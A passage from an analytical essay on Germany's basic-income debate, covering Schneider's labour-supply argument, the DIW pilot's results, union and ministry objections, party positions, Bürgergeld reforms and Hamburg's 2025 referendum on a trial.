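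A payment only to the people left behind would cost much less. If retraining did not work for 500,000 people and each got €1,000 a month, the total would be €6 billion a year. Germany could pay that without a new tax system, and premise 5 would be easy to defend. But a payment that stops when somebody finds work discourages them from looking for it, much as basic security does now.

### The payment and the tax

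Schneider distinguishes two ways a basic income could reduce work. His paper names Kaeser, the Siemens chief, among the supporters who say that digitalisation will leave too few jobs for everyone, a stronger claim than Kaeser had made.

Schneider imagines somebody who earns €15 an hour, loses 30 per cent of it in tax and contributions, and chooses to work 40 hours a week. Schneider then supposes that she gets €1,000 a month that nobody has to pay for. The more money she has, the less another euro is worth to her compared with an hour off, so she cuts her week to 24 hours, which economists call the income effect.

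Schneider then adds the tax, set so that a full-time worker ends up with exactly as much as before, about €1,820 a month. But she would now get €1,000 of that without working, so her job adds only €820, or about €4.70 an hour instead of €10.50. In his diagram, she almost stops working. People who don't work pay no income tax, so the rate has to go up again for those who do.

The figures of 24 hours and near zero are illustrations that depend on how much Schneider assumes people value free time. He also cites the IZA's estimates and a 2007 simulation in which Clemens Fuest, later president of the ifo Institute in Munich, and two colleagues reached similar conclusions about Althaus's scheme. Schneider expects that hardly anyone would do badly paid work unless employers paid more for it, whereas the unions feared that a basic income would push wages down.

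The BDA also worried that people would live at the public's expense. Yet in the same paper it criticized supporters for forgetting that work also brings recognition, contact with others and chances to get ahead. If that is right, most people have good reasons to keep their jobs even with a basic income.

iwd's *Soll Deutschland ein bedingungsloses Grundeinkommen einführen?* (February 2019) presented two researchers' contrasting views on whether Germany should introduce an unconditional basic income, without mentioning Kaeser. Dominik Enste, a business ethicist at the German Economic Institute in Cologne, objected above all to the lack of conditions. People able to work would not have to look for a job, and everyone would get the same amount, whether rich or poor and whether they lived in Munich or Rostock. By his figures, it takes €2,500 in Munich to live as well as on €1,500 in Rostock.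 Jürgen Schupp, a sociologist at the DIW, answered "perhaps". He wanted to test several models for three to five years while the labour market was still healthy, and acknowledged that an unconditional income might do more harm than good. An experiment could show whether Enste was right about people's behaviour, but not whether it is fair to support somebody who could work and chooses not to.

### The German experiment

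Schupp got his experiment when Mein Grundeinkommen and the DIW ran one with several universities, and more than two million people applied. According to DW, the German international broadcaster, the researchers chose 122 people at random to receive €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021. A comparison group of 1,580 people got no payment but answered the same questions. The participants were between 21 and 40, lived alone and already earned at least €1,100 a month, the American broadcaster KVIA reported. Around 140,000 private donors provided the money, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. BIEN adds that the payment did not reduce recipients' state benefits.

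*Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found that recipients of the basic income neither withdrew from the labour market nor significantly cut their hours. Their mental health improved and they were more satisfied with their lives. They gave away nearly 8 per cent of the money to charity or family and friends.

Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Income and Labor Supply*, looked at work in more detail, using official records as well as the surveys. They also question whether theory predicts a fall in work, since somebody with a basic income can hold out for a job that suits them and may then stay in it longer. The payment did not change how many people had jobs or how often they moved between them. There was a small shift towards part-time work, which could have been chance. If the estimated shift is real, it would cost the state about 7.5 per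 cent of the payment in lost revenue, or €90 a month per recipient. Across the €1,105 billion in the DIW's simulation, the same percentage would be about €83 billion a year. That is a very rough extrapolation from 122 people, but it shows that an effect too small to be statistically significant in such a sample could still matter for public finances.

The experiment counts against the first half of Schneider's argument. He gave the example of a worker who went from 40 hours to 24 because of the payment alone, but the experiment found no reduction close to that.

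But he had also explained, four years before the payments began, why experiments of this kind prove less than their supporters hope. Donors funded the basic income, so the recipients' tax rates did not rise and they earned as much from an additional hour of work as before. In a national scheme, the same people would face marginal rates of perhaps 68 per cent. The payment was also temporary. Three years at €1,200 a month comes to €43,200, which is not enough to give up a career for at thirty, and anyone who did might struggle to find another job afterwards. Few people would volunteer for an experiment that tested the tax as well, because the researchers would have to take more than half of every additional euro they earned, permanently.

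The BDA expected women in particular to work less, and mothers and people with a working partner are probably the most likely to do so, but everyone in the experiment lived alone. The experiment also left out the older workers Kaeser was worried about. Bernhard and colleagues did find a small increase in the number of recipients who took up training or education. This counts against Schneider's prediction that a basic income would destroy the incentive to learn, though people under forty have more years to benefit from a new qualification than a 58-year-old fitter does.

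## Whether basic income was the right remedy: unions and politicians

Unions, the labour ministry and most political parties accepted Kaeser's third premise, that society must provide for anyone who loses a livelihood to digital change. But they were the strongest opponents of his fourth, that only a kind of basic income would do this. They thought society owed these people a way back into work, and feared that a monthly payment would become an excuse for not offering one.

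### IG Metall's answer to Kaeser

The most direct reply came from IG Metall in March 2018. Smolenski and colleagues print Kaeser's remark beside his photograph as a typical example of the argument for a basic income based on digitalisation, and later return to him by name. They write that his words already hinted that a basic income could become an *Auffangbecken*, a holding pool for people whom society has left behind and shut out. They add that some supporters even intend this.

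Kaeser had said that people must be "provided for". The union wanted to start by asking how people could stay healthy and well trained enough to keep working, rather than how they could leave the labour market well provided for.

In January 2018 Germany already had 2.57 million registered unemployed, about 900,000 of them long-term. A wider count of more than 3.5 million included people over 58 whom the job centres could no longer place and no longer counted as unemployed. The 58-year-old fitter could easily have ended up among them. The union feared that once everyone had an income, politicians would consider their duty done and make less effort to get such people into jobs. It expected well-educated people with good contacts to manage without that effort, while the others would get a monthly payment but find it even harder to get work.

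This is a prediction about politics, and Smolenski and colleagues give no example of a country where it came true. It is most plausible if the basic income uses up the money for training. Many left-wing supporters of a basic income want to pay for both, though the sums in the previous section suggest that this would be hard.

The holding-pool objection is stronger against the modest version of Kaeser's proposal, a payment only to people who cannot keep up, than against the ambitious one, a payment to everybody. The modest version would mark its recipients as surplus unless it came with training that led to a job, while a payment that went to the chief executive as well as the fitter would not mark anyone. Smolenski and colleagues were arguing against an unconditional basic income, which Siemens had said Kaeser was not demanding, but this objection may apply to his actual position.

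Their alternative, *Sozialstaat 4.0* (Welfare State 4.0), begins before anyone loses a job. Employers who could foresee that technology would change people's work would have to negotiate over training and an equivalent or better post in the same firm. Works councils, the elected bodies that represent a firm's employees, could insist on training. A new short-time allowance would replace part of people's wages while they retrained. The union also wanted higher basic security payments and looser rules on which jobs claimants must accept.

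Under this plan the fitter might start a course at 56, when his employer ordered the robots, instead of at 58, after his dismissal. He would still need to find an employer who could use him afterwards. If he did not, he would end up on a more generous form of basic security with fewer demands, which is fairly close to "a kind of basic income".

### Wages and the freedom to refuse a job

Left-wing supporters argue that a secure income would let workers refuse bad jobs, so employers would have to pay more for unpleasant work. Smolenski and colleagues expect the opposite because they think a basic income would act as a wage subsidy for every employer in the country.

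Suppose a shop assistant takes home €1,500 a month. If the state gave her another €1,000, her employer could cut her take-home pay to €500 and she would still have €1,500. Unions could no longer argue for a minimum wage by saying that a full-time job must pay enough to live on. The fear of such pay cuts has some basis, since Götz Werner, the founder of a drugstore chain, wrote on his foundation's website that pay could fall by the amount of the basic income.

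But the shop assistant would keep a basic income if she quit, unlike an ordinary wage subsidy. Few people would work full time for an extra €500, so Schneider expected that employers would have to pay more for such jobs.

The union answers that most workers could not afford to carry out the threat. They would not want to live on a basic income alone, so they would keep competing for a limited number of jobs and accept what firms offered. IG Metall's pay scales make this plausible for its own members. In 2017 the lowest pay group in Baden-Württemberg's metal and electrical industry earned €2,299 a month before tax, and the benchmark group €3,107. A worker with a mortgage based on that pay could not live on €1,000 for long, but a cleaner who takes home €1,300 could, so the supporters' argument is strongest for the worst-paid jobs.

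Smolenski and colleagues also use the supporters' argument when they defend unemployment insurance. They write that good benefits are the best support for wage negotiations, because people without them have to accept low pay or unhealthy conditions. The insurance pays 60 per cent of the previous net wage, or 67 per cent to parents, so a fitter who took home €2,200 would get at least €1,320, more than a basic income of €1,000. But the benefit is temporary, and it protects dismissed workers better than those who leave a bad job, because somebody who resigns without good reason can lose up to twelve weeks of payments.

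The German experiment offers little evidence for the supporters' argument, since recipients changed jobs no more often than the comparison group. But an experiment with 122 people cannot show how employers would behave if every applicant had a basic income.

Tönshoff, Brandherm and Philipps (2017) also doubted that scarce labour would push up wages. *(K)ein bedingungsloses Grundeinkommen, bitte!*, their paper for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, which is close to the Social Democrats, noted that care homes that could not find staff tended to recruit immigrants or leave posts empty. They were addressing the general argument, though they noted that basic income had supporters in large German companies. They also pointed out that Straubhaar and Althaus wanted to limit or abolish protections such as the minimum wage and the rules on dismissal. Under such models, the union would have good reason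 to worry about wages, because workers would lose legal protection when they gained the payment.

### Women's work and unequal needs

Anke Hassel, then scientific director of the WSI, the research institute of the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation, warned that a basic income would make the "housewife marriage" possible again. Smolenski and colleagues quote her argument that women with few qualifications would see it as an obvious alternative to a badly paid part-time job, while highly qualified women would probably change their behaviour much less. Women were already doing about one and a half times as much unpaid care work as men, and 45 per cent of employed women worked part-time. Hassel feared similar harm to immigrants, who often integrate into German society through work.

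This argument leaves out that a basic income could help a woman leave an unhappy marriage as well as stay at home. The machine operator from the first section, who gets no basic security because of her husband's wages, would have €1,000 a month of her own.

Still, Hassel's prediction is plausible. The DIW's simulation implies a marginal rate of about 68 per cent, so a part-time job paying €800 would add only about €250 to the operator's income. If she has a parent to care for, she might well give up the job and consider herself better off. The union would count this as a loss, because she would fall behind at work and employers would feel less pressure to treat women equally.

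Smolenski and colleagues take another objection from Christoph Butterwegge, a political scientist in Cologne, who argues that paying everyone the same amount ignores differences in need. A healthy person who owns a house outright would get as much as a tenant in Munich with a disability. Straubhaar's flat tax would not correct this, because it depends on income, not on rent or illness.

Supporters in the left-wing party Die Linke had a better answer: according to Tönshoff and colleagues, the party supporters' model includes supplements for people with particular needs, such as the chronically ill and expectant parents. But officials then have to check who qualifies, so the basic income loses some of the simplicity that attracted its other supporters. Some people also need things that money alone cannot supply. Tönshoff and colleagues mention education, childcare and transport, and an extra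 €1,000 does not help somebody get to a training course if there is no bus.

### The labour ministry's proposals

On 24 November 2016, four days after the newspaper report about Kaeser, the Social Democratic labour minister, Andrea Nahles, presented her budget to parliament. She mentioned neither him nor basic income in her speech (Nahles 2016, *Rede der Bundesministerin für Arbeit und Soziales, Andrea Nahles, zum Haushaltsgesetz 2017*). She said that employment was at a record level and that everyone should have the chance to take part in it. For people who did not yet have that chance, she had increased funding for a programme aimed at the most disadvantaged. For everybody else, she promised heavy investment in training.

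Five days later Nahles was to present a draft of her white paper on the future of work. The conference programme, BMAS's *Arbeiten 4.0* (2016), lists a discussion between her and the heads of the BDA and IG Metall, Ingo Kramer and Jörg Hofmann. The next panel was titled "No end of work in sight". The organisers had almost certainly chosen that title before they read the newspaper report of Kaeser's claim, although it looks like an answer to him. Guests had to register by 20 November, the day the report appeared. The organisers had also invited Siemens's head of personnel, Janina Kugel, to the closing discussion.

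BMAS's *Weissbuch Arbeiten 4.0* says the ministry did not actively discuss a basic income during its consultation, partly because it saw no need for such a change of system and no public acceptance of one. The lack of public acceptance was open to dispute. Smolenski and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which 58 per cent of Germans favoured a basic income after reading a definition of it. But support was 64 per cent when the definition stressed the advantages and 46 per cent when it stressed the drawbacks, so many people had probably not made up their minds.

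The ministry's main objection resembled the union's. It feared a division between people with jobs and people who depended on a basic income, by choice or not, and had no claim to the state's help in finding work. People would lose that claim under schemes that replace the whole welfare state, but a government could pay a basic income and keep the job centres.

The ministry also suggested that if automation did reduce the amount of work, as Kaeser's more pessimistic allies expected, people could share the gains through higher wages and shorter hours. This seriously challenges premise 4, because it offers another remedy for the loss of work. It would help the fitter less, since he could take over the hours that others give up only if he could do their jobs.

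The ministry wanted to gradually turn unemployment insurance into an "employment insurance" that would help people whose work was changing, before they lost their jobs. They would have a right to independent careers advice and, eventually, to training. In *Weißbuch Arbeiten 4.0 macht die richtigen Vorschläge* (Patuzzi 2017), a training official of the union confederation DGB welcomed the proposals but warned that it would reflect badly on education policy if responsibility for funding training kept moving to the Federal Employment Agency.

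The ministry's most original idea was a personal account for everyone starting work. The state would make a single payment into it, as a kind of "social inheritance", which people could spend on training, starting a business, caring for a relative or easing into retirement. Those who had not been to university at public expense might get more. Account holders could also save up working time and take it with them from one employer to the next. According to IZA's *Das Persönliche Erwerbstätigenkonto*, the ministry commissioned a team led by Werner Eichhorst to study similar accounts abroad.

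The account resembles a basic income more than the ministry's criticism suggests. Everybody would get the money without a means test and could use it to stop working for a while. A credit of €12,000, for example, would cover a year at €1,000 a month. But people could spend it only on approved purposes, and when it was gone they would have to earn their living again.

The account would also have given nothing to older workers such as the 58-year-old fitter, because the ministry wanted to limit the starting credit to new entrants. Its reason was that young people would have to bear more of the cost of an ageing population. No government has since introduced the account.

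### Divided parties

Die Linke was the most openly divided. Katja Kipping, its co-chair until 2021, had campaigned for a basic income for years, while Butterwegge, the party's candidate for federal president in 2017, was one of the idea's best-known opponents. In its 2017 manifesto the party called basic income controversial among its members and left the matter open. In a 2022 ballot about 57 per cent of those voting supported adding it to the party's programme.

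The Social Democrats were more united in rejecting basic income. The SPD (2019), now led by Nahles, promised a "right to work" in its proposal for a new welfare state. Society would commit to finding everyone a place in working life instead of buying its way out of that responsibility with a basic income. The party said it shared the supporters' wish for secure incomes and more control over working time. Tönshoff and colleagues had gone further and urged sceptics to learn from the idea. They recommended publicly supported career breaks and a social inheritance, and thought politicians should consider Straubhaar's proposal to tax income from capital like income from work, even without a basic income.

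In 2020 the Greens adopted unconditional basic income as a guiding idea in their party programme, against the wishes of their leaders, who in practice favoured a means-tested guarantee without penalties. In their 2021 manifesto, the Free Democrats still wanted to combine tax-funded benefits into a single payment and let recipients keep more of what they earned. This would address the high withdrawal rates that Straubhaar criticised, but not the loss of a livelihood.

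Althaus's party, the Christian Democrats, never adopted his solidarity citizens' income, which he called a Bürgergeld. The party's opposition had hardened by March 2024, when its national executive complained that even the name of the existing benefit, also called Bürgergeld, stood for the idea of an unconditional basic income.

### Votes and reforms up to 2026

Bündnis Grundeinkommen, a party whose only demand was a basic income, won about 97,000 votes, or 0.2 per cent, in the 2017 federal election. The result is a poor measure of support for the idea, because the party had no chance of entering parliament and voting for it meant giving up any say on other issues.

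The coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats introduced Bürgergeld in January 2023. Despite the name, it kept the means test and the duty to look for work. But, as IG Metall had demanded, it ended the rule that job centres should put quick placement before training. It also paid people an extra €150 a month while they worked towards a vocational qualification, and protected savings of up to €40,000 for a single person during the first year. The machine operator would no longer have had to use up modest savings straight away, but her husband's wages would still have counted in the means test.

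In April 2024 the coalition added a training allowance (*Qualifizierungsgeld*) for employees whose jobs were at risk from structural change. It replaces 60 or 67 per cent of the net pay they lose while retraining, and their employer pays for the course. The allowance is close to the short-time allowance that IG Metall proposed in 2018. It is probably Germany's best policy response so far to Kaeser's second premise, but it only helps workers whose employers want to keep them.

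The next government, a coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, returned to stricter conditions. In December 2025 its cabinet approved a bill to replace Bürgergeld with a new basic security benefit, planned for July 2026. Finding people work would again generally take priority over training, the first-year protection of savings would end, and people who missed appointments or refused jobs would face harsher benefit cuts.

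Two months before the cabinet's decision, Hamburg voted on whether to test a basic income. According to Basic Income Today's *Voters in Hamburg, Germany decline to experiment with basic income by referendum*, campaigners wanted the city to give 2,000 randomly chosen residents €1,346 a month plus health insurance for three years. The city would have deducted other income from the payments, so recipients would have gained less from working. The trial could therefore have tested part of Schneider's objection, which the donor-funded experiment could not. Without the deductions, the monthly payments would have cost about €97 million over the three years.

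The campaigners had first collected signatures for a trial in 2020, but Hamburg's constitutional court stopped that attempt in 2023 at the request of the city's government of Social Democrats and Greens. The Greens helped block the trial even though their national party had adopted basic income as a guiding idea.

Opponents of the revised plan mainly cited fairness and the shortage of workers. In FDP Hamburg's cross-party appeal, *Überparteilicher Wahlaufruf*, they wrote that everybody in a community of solidarity should contribute what they can, and that "work is participation". They called the payment a bonus for working less or not at all, and said the trial was useless because Hamburg could not introduce a basic income by itself. The last point is weak, since a city can produce evidence for a decision the federal parliament has to make.

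On 12 October 2025, Hamburg voters rejected the basic income trial by 62.7 to 37.3 per cent, on a turnout of 43.7 per cent. Statistikamt Nord's *Endgültige Ergebnisse der Volksentscheide "Hamburg testet Grundeinkommen" und "Hamburger Zukunftsentscheid" am 12.10.2025* (2025) lists 212,680 yes votes, about 50,000 fewer than the minimum the proposal needed in addition to a majority. On the same day, 53.2 per cent approved a stricter climate law, so voters were not simply against change.

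Support varied widely across the city. Statistikamt Nord's *Endgültiges Ergebnis des Volksentscheides "Hamburg testet Grundeinkommen" am 12.10.2025 nach Bezirken* (2025) shows 27.8 per cent in favour in Wandsbek and 39.6 per cent in Hamburg-Nord. The result is better evidence of public acceptance than the 2017 survey, because the voters had heard a campaign and would have had to pay. But some of them may have liked the idea of a basic income and disliked this trial.

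In *Rede von Bundeskanzler Merz beim 23. Bundeskongresses des Deutschen Gewerkschaftsbundes*, Chancellor Friedrich Merz (2026) told the unions in May that Germany was losing more than 100,000 industrial jobs a year because it had put off reform for too long. He mainly blamed high taxes and social contributions, energy prices and bureaucracy rather than technology, and planned to double the country's data-centre capacity between 2025 and 2030.

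Merz also promised a plan that year for a simple, uniform and largely digital benefit system. Supporters of a basic income had long wanted simpler benefits, but his government was tightening the conditions they wanted to abolish. He did share their concern that workers should benefit from the wealth that capital produces, and he wanted to build up funded pensions so that workers would own part of it.

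The services union ver.di focused on working conditions in its approach to AI. In November 2026, it and a research institute published ten principles on how firms could use AI to innovate while protecting their employees' interests. Fraunhofer IAO's *Gute Arbeit mit KI* (2026) describes these principles.
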